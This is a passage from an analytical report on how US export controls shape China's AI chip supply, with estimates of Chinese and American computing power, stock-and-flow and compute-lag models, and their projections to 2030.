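Huawei has also sped up its roadmap. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Ascend 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, and that Huawei plans a new chip every year until 2029. The company aims to double performance with each of the next two generations. Forkast cites a forecast that China's capacity to make AI chips will exceed its demand by 2028.

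Huawei is growing, but Nvidia is growing faster. If Patel and colleagues have the 2025 mix right, Huawei's computing power rose from about 550,000 H100e in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026, a 60 percent increase. The world's yearly supply has been more than tripling. An earlier launch date does not produce more memory, and a forecast of factory capacity is a poor guide to the number of finished chips when SMIC already has dies waiting for HBM.

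Epoch AI calculates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. CXMT's expansion would then do little more than replace the foreign stockpile. The estimate is probably too low, since it leaves out smuggled HBM and all chips with slower memory. However, Huawei's published roadmap includes no more chips with slower memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for much of inference, Huawei's share in 2028 would be 3.2 percent.

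The constraint also changes over those years. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic out of each gigabyte. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the first ratio to fall to 11 and the second to rise to 9:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The second ratio rises because TSMC's processes keep improving. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, and SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more. Huawei is trying to compensate by stacking one layer of circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans to use the method in its Ascend chips in 2030. Nvidia will probably have stacked chips made on a much finer process by 2028.

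In Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e, roughly doubling its output every year from 2026. That output would be very large by today's standards, but still only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### From a denied machine to a missing chip

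A ban on chip sales reduces a buyer's supply from the next missed shipment, but a ban on chipmaking machines takes years to have the same effect because the machines already in China keep working. The factories lose the extra output they would have gotten from more machines, or the more advanced chips they could have made with better ones.

CXMT's new factory in Shanghai gives an idea of the minimum delay between a missed equipment delivery and a loss of chips. Its machines are due to be installed in the second half of 2026, and volume production should follow in 2027. Producing and packaging an Ascend die takes another eight months. So even if a factory had no machines in reserve, a missed delivery today would reduce the supply of AI chips perhaps a year and a half to two years from now.

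Chinese factories have stockpiled equipment. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* reports that China imported $30.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, two-thirds of it from Japan and the Netherlands. Patel and colleagues explain that the rules helped, because the United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment controls and leaves their governments to write their own, which arrive six months later or never. In the meantime, Chinese buyers place rush orders. CXMT bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, which didn't happen. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024. ASML could also still sell China some DUV machines capable of making 7-nanometre chips.

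As a result, the controls have done little so far to stop Chinese factories from growing. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add capacity for 85,000 wafers a month in 2026, more than Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron will add. But the controls have limited what the factories can make. Nvidia's last chip on a 7-nanometre process was the A100 in 2020, when the EUV restrictions were about a year old. At that point, SMIC's lack of EUV machines made no difference to how Chinese chips compared with Nvidia's. Two years later Nvidia moved to a finer process with the H100, and in 2026 Huawei's newest chip still has only half the H100's speed. The lack of EUV machines has put Chinese factories at a greater disadvantage with each generation since.

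How long the equipment controls hold China back depends mostly on when it can build its own lithography machines. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports that SMIC was testing a Chinese DUV machine in September 2025. Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly also built an EUV prototype, with former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) describes such prototypes as most likely far from reliable. It places SMIC three to five years behind TSMC, and CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory companies. Epoch AI doesn't expect China's own advanced lithography machines to make a difference until after 2030. Even after receiving a working Chinese EUV machine, a factory would need a year or more before it could ship chips in quantity.

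### Did the controls speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency?

Many critics argue that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, says they have accelerated China's efforts, citing Huawei. TSMC made the first Ascend chip in 2019, and by 2022 Huawei was producing the improved 910B in mainland China. But TSMC later made enough dies for 800,000 910Bs, which weakens the example.

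Feith replies that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without facing comparable restrictions. The history of its chip policy supports him. The government began its largest programme in 2014 and 2015 and put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. It aimed for Chinese companies to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by 2025, but they reached only about 30 percent.

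This shows where the drive came from but not whether the controls made it more effective. CSIS also dates the programme to 2014, and argues that it had lacked willing customers. Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign machines because they were better, until the fear of losing them gave them a reason to buy Chinese. Chinese suppliers had 10 to 15 percent of the home market for chipmaking equipment before the tighter controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. A policy that was already ten years old does not easily explain such a sudden rise, although CSIS thinks that most of the growth was in machines for older kinds of chips.

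The controls have so far reduced China's output of AI chips by far more than the extra effort they prompted has raised it. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had been able to buy enough memory. With access to TSMC as well, it could have made much better chips. That balance may change in the 2030s if Chinese toolmakers succeed with lithography. The controls will then have brought that success forward, though nobody can now measure by how much. Relaxing the controls would not fully reverse their effects, because Chinese factories are already redesigning their production lines to do without American machines.

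## How much computing power does China have now, and how far behind is it?

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 4.6 million H100e in October 2026, including chips they rent abroad. That is about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. American companies have about seven times as much in total and perhaps 16 times as much for training. Other methods give estimates for China from 3.6 million to 6 million H100e, so the 4.6 million figure could be off by a quarter or more.

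### Adding up the chips

ChinaTalk published the most transparent total of China's computing power in April 2026. It adds up the amounts from all four ways a Chinese company can get computing power.

| Source | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
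| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Only 1.8 million of the 2.8 million H100e was in China. Among Chinese-designed chips, Huawei's accounted for about 700,000 H100e, Alibaba's for 70,500, Cambricon's for 44,000, and those of seven smaller companies for about 89,000 combined. ChinaTalk left out the smallest chipmakers, which publish no specifications, and did not subtract chips that have burned out.

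The low and high ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. The true total would be at either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million would be fairer. But the errors may not be independent, because smuggled and rented chips are easy to confuse.

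### Working back from demand

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated the total from demand for computing power instead of counting chips. Corvino estimated that China's AI services, from chatbots and business software to video generation and surveillance, need 237,000 H100e at any moment. Chips in service don't run at full capacity, so Corvino assumed 55 percent utilization. Corvino estimated that training needed another 128,000 H100e, scaling up from what DeepSeek disclosed about training its V3 model.

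237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000 ≈ 560,000

That is the minimum China would need. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of China's AI chips are running at any given moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online.

560,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

The two totals are nearly identical, and neither author had seen the other's number, but the agreement is weak confirmation because one of the estimates could have matched almost any plausible count of chips. It depends on the 20 percent figure, which is a judgement based on conversations and on what others have proposed. Corvino's range for that figure is 10 to 30 percent. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

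The method also seems to count some idle time twice. The 128,000 H100e for training already allows for clusters that train for only four months a year, and the 20 percent allows again for chips that sit idle between runs. If the 20 percent instead meant the share of the fleet's capacity doing useful work, the calculation should start from the average load, which is 237,000 H100e for inference plus about 34,000 for training spread over the year. The total would then be under 1.4 million H100e.

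The inputs are also guesses. The largest item in the inference figure is business use, at about 50,000 H100e, which Corvino set at roughly 40 percent of the American level. Another 45,000 H100e covers surveillance, military and industrial uses, the number Corvino trusted least.

### How much of the rise since April is growth?

The Institute for Progress puts China's computing power at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by ServerNews. That is 1.8 million more than ChinaTalk's total. Most of the difference is real growth, because ChinaTalk's April count mainly covers chips sold by the end of 2025.

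The institute estimated rented chips at about 1 million H100e. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that the institute attributes a further fifth of China's supply to smuggling. The rest must be legal purchases and Chinese chips. The table is in millions of H100e.

| | ChinaTalk, April | Institute for Progress, October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
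| Legal purchases and Chinese chips | 1.4 | 2.7 | +1.3 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Rented chips | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.8 | 4.6 | +1.8 |

New chips can account for all of the first row. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 730,000 H100e over ten months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* forecasts about a million chips from Alibaba and Baidu in 2026 and 300,000 from Cambricon. These chips are slow, so ten months of that output would add about 180,000 H100e at the speeds ChinaTalk used in April. Nvidia's licensed sales added at most 96,000 H100e.

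Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026. A card under the export limit has less than a third of an H100's TPP, so a million of them count for at most about 300,000 H100e. Everything counted so far adds up to 1.3 million H100e. This total matches the institute's estimate a little more closely than it should, because it counts the cards at their legal maximum and the institute may not have counted them.

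Part of the apparent rise in smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk using different estimation methods. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was already about 200,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's, so only the remaining 250,000 or so looks like new smuggling.

A change in counting method hides some of the growth in rented chips. ChinaTalk's April figure was probably too high, and companies were probably renting closer to half a million H100e at the start of the year. With that correction and Epoch AI's figure for smuggling, China's total at the end of 2025 would have been about 2.5 million H100e. It would then have grown by about 2.1 million in ten months, more than the headline figures suggest.

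The November model in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* implies an even higher total. If 1.2 million rented H100e is a fifth of China's supply, the total is about 6 million. The institute published its figure only weeks earlier, so nearly all of the difference must come from the methods used.

The institute expected China to have 8.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, about 65 percent of it from US-designed chips. It made the forecast before BIS restricted rentals in November 2026, and it expected renting to supply 1.8 million of the increase. If rentals instead stayed at 1 million, the total would be 7 million and the US-designed share would be about 56 percent.

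### The official figures in exaflops

Chinese officials measure the country's AI computing power in exaflops, each a billion billion operations a second. Converting exaflops to H100s requires knowing how many bits each number in those operations has. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives the official total for June 2025 as 788 exaflops at 16 bits. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

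1 exaflop ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 1,011 H100s

So one official exaflop is very nearly a thousand H100e. The later figures come without a number format, but one of them can be checked. The industry ministry's total for June 2026 was 2,185 exaflops, up 177 percent in a year, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*. That implies 789 exaflops for June 2025, so the ministry was evidently still counting at 16 bits. The table converts the other figures on the assumption that they are also 16-bit. If any were 8-bit, their H100e would halve.

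| Date | Who counted | Exaflops | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Official conference data | 788 | 0.8 |
| End of 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.6 |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.2 |
| September 2026 | China Center for Information Industry Development | 2,592 | 2.6 |
| 2026 (forecast) | IDC and Inspur | 2,577 | 2.6 |
| 2030 (target) | Industry ministry | 9,800 | 9.9 |

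The figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), probably doesn't belong in the same series as the others. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* reports that the total in September 2026 was 146 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies 1,054 exaflops in September 2025. To reach 1,590 by December, China would have had to install about 540,000 H100e in three months, nearly as much as Huawei produced in all of 2025. It is more likely that the National Data Administration counts facilities that the other sources leave out. Global Times also reports that IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect growth of 87.9 percent in 2026, so their figure for 2025 must have been about 1,371 exaflops.

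The official totals presumably cover only facilities in China, so the estimates compared with them here exclude chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate for the end of 2025 is then 1.8 million H100 equivalents, compared with an official 1.6 million. The Institute for Progress's estimate for the autumn of 2026 is 3.6 million, compared with an official 2.6 million.

Smuggled chips could account for most of that last gap. Data centres that use them have good reason not to report to a ministry, and without them the institute's figure drops to 2.7 million, close to the official 2.6 million. But the official totals may also include computing power left out of the chip counts, such as processors older than the A100, chips from the smallest Chinese makers, and equipment in half-empty government centres, so the close match could come from errors that cancel out. Adding the institute's 1 million rented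 H100e to the official figure gives 3.6 million, a reasonable low estimate of what Chinese companies can use.

China also doesn't use all of its installed computing power. ServerNews reports that data centres built under a national programme to move computing to western China are standing idle and that their capacity is hard to sell. This supports Corvino's assumption of low utilisation, but doesn't confirm the 20 percent figure.

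### The American lead

The United States publishes no national total because private companies own most of its data centres and measure them in different ways, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). A comparison therefore has to start from chip sales. Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of them. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, more than the institute's estimate for all of China ten months later.

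Epoch AI estimates China's share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 percent, but that leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and every Chinese brand except Huawei. Including them brings China's total to the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 12 percent of the world's computing power.

The world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, the stock in October 2026 was:

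20 million × 2.6^(10/12) ≈ 44 million H100e

China's 4.6 million H100e would be a little over 10 percent of the world total. Its stock nearly doubled in ten months, but its share of the world total slipped slightly. If the five American companies still held 70 percent of the world total, they had about 31 million H100e, nearly seven times China's stock.

Chinese officials and academics describe a much narrower gap. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share of the world's computing capacity at 21 percent and the United States' at 46 percent, according to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). His figures include non-AI computing, but that can't fully explain the narrower gap, because AI makes up more than four-fifths of China's official total. Interfax puts China's total for all computing at just over 3,100 exaflops.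 If that is 21 percent of the world's capacity, the world has under 15,000 exaflops, or about 15 million H100e. Epoch AI counted more than that in AI chips alone at the end of 2025, so the world total implied by Wu's figures seems to miss a great deal of American computing power.

The 16-fold American advantage, another Institute for Progress estimate, refers to computing power for training. 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, applies it to AI computing power in general, but a ratio of about seven fits the stock figures better. The training ratio should be larger, because China's total includes H20s, gaming cards and Ascends with slow memory, which are much more useful for running models than for training them. ChinaTalk's November figures imply that only about three-fifths of China's computing power is suitable for training the most advanced models. If nearly all the American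 stock is suitable, the ratio rises from seven to about eleven. The remaining difference between eleven and 16 may come from how each country's companies divide their chips between training and running models, which few of them disclose.

The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. The gap in what each country can use is much smaller, mainly because most of China's computing power comes from American chips.

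Some American politicians want to cap the ratio by law or regulation. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes a December 2025 proposal by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, to limit China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's. The estimates above put China at about 15 percent already.

The ratio of American to Chinese spending is nearly the same as the ratio of their stocks of computing power. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that the five big American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, a ratio of seven and a half to one. Both were growing by roughly 80 percent a year, so the ratio was fairly stable. But Chinese buyers often get less for their money. Tom's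 Hardware reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 internationally sold for $2.8 million in China in October.

Stanford's AI Index gives a more lopsided comparison: private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China (Fortune, 2026). That 23-to-1 ratio is a poor guide to computing power because Chinese government funds make some of the investments that private investors make in America. China's industry ministry plans to spend 3.7 trillion yuan ($532 billion) on information infrastructure under its current five-year plan. Even if all of that went to AI, it would come to about $106 billion a year.

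### What one laboratory can assemble

A country's total computing power is a poor guide to the largest model one of its companies can train, because no company has access to all the country's chips. In America too, the leading laboratories use less than half of the country's AI computing power, but individual American clusters are far larger than Chinese ones.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e, about a quarter of Epoch AI's total for China. A larger Chinese site at Ulanqab, possibly ByteDance's, has about 123,000 H100e and should reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).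 Ulanqab is now about as large as the biggest American site was two years ago. The first Colossus site reached 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 the following February, and Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months.

Chinese companies may have larger clusters abroad. Three sites in Johor make up most of the rented capacity that ChinaTalk counts, and they must average the equivalent of more than 200,000 H100s each, though several tenants may share a site. According to ChinaTalk, all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad add up to roughly what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

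Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for slower chips by combining four or ten times as many, since it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk objects that Chinese companies don't have the extra chips, and that the chips they do have are divided among fierce competitors. To match an American lab, a Chinese company would need a larger share of China's chips than any American lab has of America's.

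Beijing could in principle force chip owners to pool their chips, but it has made little progress in pooling the computing power it already oversees. Its national platform monitors 1,129 facilities, but at the end of 2025 it could assign work to only 110 of the official 1,590 exaflops. Even if it could assign work to all of them, chips in different cities would not work as a single cluster.

Production also limits the size of new clusters. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by TechNode (2026). The order equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The chips would provide about 80,000 H100e. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and currently has no plans to train on them.

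## Why does restricting chip sales produce a gradual gap instead of a sudden stop?

A company that can no longer buy chips can still use the ones it has. Even a complete ban on sales would therefore take years to reduce China's computing power by much, and the actual rules have left Chinese companies several ways to add to it. Their computing power keeps growing, but more slowly than America's, so the American lead widens each year. If America kept up its recent growth and China grew at the rate the Institute for Progress forecast implies, that lead would go from about 7 to 1 to about 37 to 1 in four years.

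### Stock and flow

The computing power a country has is a stock, and the chips it adds each year are a flow.

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + additions

A sales ban reduces only the number of chips added to the stock. How quickly existing chips are retired depends on how long they stay useful, and the Institute for Progress found that AI companies have used each recent generation to train leading models for an average of about four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which dates from 2022. That four-year period may get shorter because Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year instead of every two or three. But chips too old to train leading models can still run finished ones, so four years probably understates their working life.

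Suppose a country's chip purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year when a ban stopped them completely, and that its companies retired every chip after four years. The country would lose only 4 percent of its computing power by the end of the first year, 14 percent by the end of the second and 38 percent by the end of the third, because most of its chips would have been nearly new when the ban began. Its companies would retire the rest in the fourth year. Epoch AI similarly says that global chip sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's stock even if chips lasted forever.

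China has never faced a ban like that. Its legal purchases from Nvidia stayed at roughly 150,000 H100e a year after the October 2023 rule, and steady purchases increase the total stock until equal computing power is retired each year. If chips last four years, those purchases alone would have raised China's stock to about 600,000 H100e and then held it there. Huawei, smugglers and foreign data centres supplied the rest of its growth.

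Sanctions on fuel work much faster than restrictions on chip sales because fuel can be used only once. When imports stop, a country has to cut its consumption as soon as its reserves run out.

Huawei uses up high-bandwidth memory as it builds chips, so production of the Ascend 910C could drop quite suddenly once its stockpile of foreign memory runs out, which Epoch AI expects in 2026. The 910Cs it has already built would keep running, though, so a sharp fall in this one source of new chips would only slow the growth of China's total computing power.

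### Ratio and compute lag

There are two useful ways to measure the gap. One is the ratio of the leader's stock to the follower's. If each side's growth factor is the number its stock multiplies by in a year, then:

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (leader's growth factor ÷ follower's growth factor)

The other is the compute lag, which is how long ago the leader had as much computing power as the follower has now.

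compute lag in months = 12 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln(leader's growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In October 2026 the five largest American owners had about 31 million H100e and Chinese companies about 4.6 million, a ratio of 6.7. The world's computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and if the American stock grew at the same rate, the lag was:

12 × ln(6.7) ÷ ln(2.6) ≈ 24 months

The formula assumes the leader grew at a constant rate. If American growth had been 3.3-fold a year, the pace of world chip sales since 2022, the lag would be only 19 months.

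The compute lag also differs from the time China needs to reach today's American level. That time depends on China's own growth, and at 1.7-fold a year it would be about 43 months. ChinaTalk measures the effect of a new rule by how much later China reaches a given level than it would have without the rule. This compares China with itself, so a rule can cause a three-month delay even when the lag behind America is two years.

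### Four years of slower growth

The example below assumes that America's stock of computing power grows 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which fits this assumption because a stock tends towards the growth rate of its additions. China's stock is assumed to grow 1.7-fold a year, the rate that would take it from 4.6 million H100e in October 2026 to the 8.8 million that the Institute for Progress forecast for the end of 2027. Stocks are in millions of H100e, and the last column compares China's stock with what it would have if it grew as fast as America's.

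| October | American stock | Chinese stock | Ratio | Compute lag (months) | Share of equal-growth stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 31 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 24 | 100% |
| 2027 | 81 | 7.8 | 10 | 29 | 65% |
| 2028 | 210 | 13 | 16 | 35 | 43% |
| 2029 | 545 | 23 | 24 | 40 | 28% |
| 2030 | 1,417 | 38 | 37 | 45 | 18% |

After one year the effect would be easy to miss. Chinese companies would have 70 percent more computing power than the year before, and the lag would have grown by only five months. By 2030 they would have eight times as much as in 2026, but less than a fifth of what they would have had with equal growth.

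If China did grow as fast as America, the ratio would stay at 6.7 and the lag at 24 months, however long the controls lasted. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast something like this. It estimated that America had about 75 percent of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, and that both shares would stay about the same through 2027.

The result depends heavily on China's growth factor, so the next table repeats the calculation with other values. America's stays at 2.6.

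| China's growth factor | Basis | Ratio in 2030 | Compute lag in 2030 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Institute for Progress forecast, with no growth in renting | 80 | 55 |
| 1.7 | Institute for Progress forecast | 37 | 45 |
| 2.1 | Estimated growth in the first ten months of 2026 | 16 | 35 |
| 2.6 | Same as America | 6.7 | 24 |
| 2.8 | Official Chinese count, June 2025 to June 2026 | 5 | 20 |

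The estimate of 2.1 covers more of what Chinese companies can use than the official count, which excludes chips rented abroad and probably most smuggled ones. But the estimate relies on rough figures for smuggling and renting. The official count alone would mean that the gap is closing, because it has grown slightly faster than the American stock.

The low forecasts may also be wrong. According to Tao, the market research firm IDC projected in 2025 that China's computing power would grow from 1,037 exaflops at the end of that year to 2,782 in 2028, or about 1.4-fold a year. By September 2026 an official research centre already counted 2,592. Growth of 1.7- to 2.1-fold a year seems the best guess if renting continues, and slower growth if the United States stops it.

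### Fixed and moving limits

A restriction doesn't have to widen the gap every year. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that the controls had raised the price of computing power for Chinese companies by about 60 percent. If that increase stayed the same, their money would buy 63 percent as much computing power each year as it would have without the controls. Their stock would fall below the level it would otherwise have reached, but would eventually grow just as fast. With the leader's stock growing 2.6-fold a year, the extra lag would level off at about six months.

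The gap keeps widening only if the penalty grows, and it does grow under a fixed performance limit, because the best chip Nvidia can sell to China stays the same while its other customers get faster ones. When Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, the H100 had nearly seven times its total processing performance (TPP). By 2025, Nvidia's best chip, the B300, had 23.6 times the H20's TPP. That figure uses the B300's speed on 4-bit numbers, which few companies yet use for training; on 8-bit numbers the ratio is about 17. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 also gave 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar, so Chinese companies could not make up the difference by spending the same amount on H20s.

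People in the industry understood this early on. In 2023 a chip executive told reporters that regulators had looked for a limit that would weaken China over time without being "immediately disruptive", according to the Taipei Times. Nvidia said that the rules required it to make products with "an expanding gap between the two markets". The handicap was small at that point. Industry experts expected the H800 to take 10 to 30 percent longer on some AI tasks. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, thought the gap would grow quickly because the computing needed for training was doubling every six to 12 months. Naveen Rao, who ran the AI start-up MosaicML, thought engineers could work around the limit for perhaps ten years. BIS replaced the limit about five months later, too soon to test either prediction properly.

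The equipment controls also work much like a fixed limit, because they hold back Chinese factories while TSMC advances. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 has about seven times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, and expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027.

Raising the limit narrows the gap. When the United States opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, the gap between the best American chip and the best one China could buy fell from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold, the same as under the October 2022 limits. The gap in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold. The Institute for Progress estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, America would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China would. With unlimited H200 sales, America would get 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. But Beijing kept most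 of the H200s out, so the higher limit added far less to China's stock of chips than it could have.

Raising the limit once, however, would narrow the gap only temporarily. If Nvidia's chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years, a 3.54-fold gap will grow back to 23.6-fold in just under four years. To keep the gap constant, the US government would have to keep raising the limit as fast as the leading chips improve. Always allowing China to buy chips one or two generations behind the leading ones would do roughly that.

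### Can America keep growing 2.6-fold a year?

The growth shown in the first table probably can't continue for four years, because it would require too much power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have the arithmetic speed of about 20 million H100s and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. At that efficiency, the 1.4 billion H100e in the table for 2030 would need about 630 gigawatts. That is 11 times the 56 gigawatts that ChinaTalk gives as the expected total capacity of American data centres at the end of 2026. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan) reports that Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

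Money may also run short. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Global spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI says that speeding up the build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

There are already faint signs that growth is slowing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

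Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Performance per watt improved by about the same factor. If spending on new chips or the electricity available for them stopped growing, the amount of computing power added would grow only about 1.3-fold a year.

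Slower American growth would change the two measures of the gap very differently. This table keeps China's growth factor at 1.7.

| America's growth factor | Ratio in 2030 | Compute lag in 2030 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 37 | 45 |
| 2.0 | 13 | 44 |
| 1.3 | 2.3 | 38 |

The lag hardly changes because China's 38 million H100e in 2030 would be only slightly more than American companies had in October 2026, and their later growth can't change that date. But being 38 months behind a leader that has barely grown is a much smaller disadvantage than being 45 months behind one that has grown 46-fold. A lag in months therefore means little without the leader's growth rate, and the ratio is the safer measure if American growth slows.

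### Stockpiles and minimum cluster sizes

The stock equation gives a smooth path only if additions are smooth, but buyers order early when they expect a ban, so their stock rises faster than usual before the rule and more slowly after it. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips that will soften the effect of the newest controls, according to Hindustan Times. Smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have less protection. A new rule can therefore seem to have little effect for a year, even though some companies run short of chips almost at once.

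Stockpiles don't last long in a market that grows this fast. If a company's needs grow 2.6-fold a year, a stockpile equal to last year's purchases lasts about six months. Stockpiled chips also lose value, because after 17 months a leading chip is only half as fast as its latest successor.

A gradual shortfall could have a much more sudden effect if training a leading model requires a minimum cluster size. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the American leaders. OpenAI needed about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4, and by 2030 a single leading model could require millions. CSIS thinks China can pool its chips to match clusters of 100,000, and probably several times that, but that pooling will fail once the minimum reaches millions. Its count of China's chips looks high, since it includes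 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate. If the count is too high, pooling would fail sooner.

Colossus 2 already has about a quarter as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined. At the seven-month doubling time that Epoch AI found, the computing power of the largest single site grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued while China's total grew 1.7-fold a year, matching the largest American site would take about half of China's computing power in late 2027 and all of it by late 2028. If the largest site grew 2.5-fold a year, the slower rate that Pilz and colleagues measured, matching it would take all of China's computing power in 2030. Long before either date, no Chinese company could realistically get enough of China's computing power to match the largest American site.

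This threshold is not absolute, because a company with a quarter of the chips can train for four times as long. But a three-month run would then take a year, and a leader growing 2.6-fold in that time would have moved on to a larger model. Companies may also learn to spread one training run over several sites. Chinese developers are reportedly already doing this, according to CSIS, and Pilz and colleagues expect American companies may too, because no single site can easily get 9 gigawatts of power. If it works well, the size of the largest site will matter less and the national total more.

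## Could the gradual gap turn into a sudden cutoff?

Some Chinese AI companies could face a sudden cutoff, but China as a whole probably would not. When the United States stopped H20 sales in 2025, the H20s already in China kept running. A company that rents its chips, however, can lose access to them. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If BIS stopped all of these rentals, Chinese companies would lose about a fifth of their computing power, and about a third of what they can use to train the most advanced models. The closest precedent is Huawei, which lost its chip manufacturer in 2020 and needed three years to recover even part of its phone business.

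### Huawei after 2020

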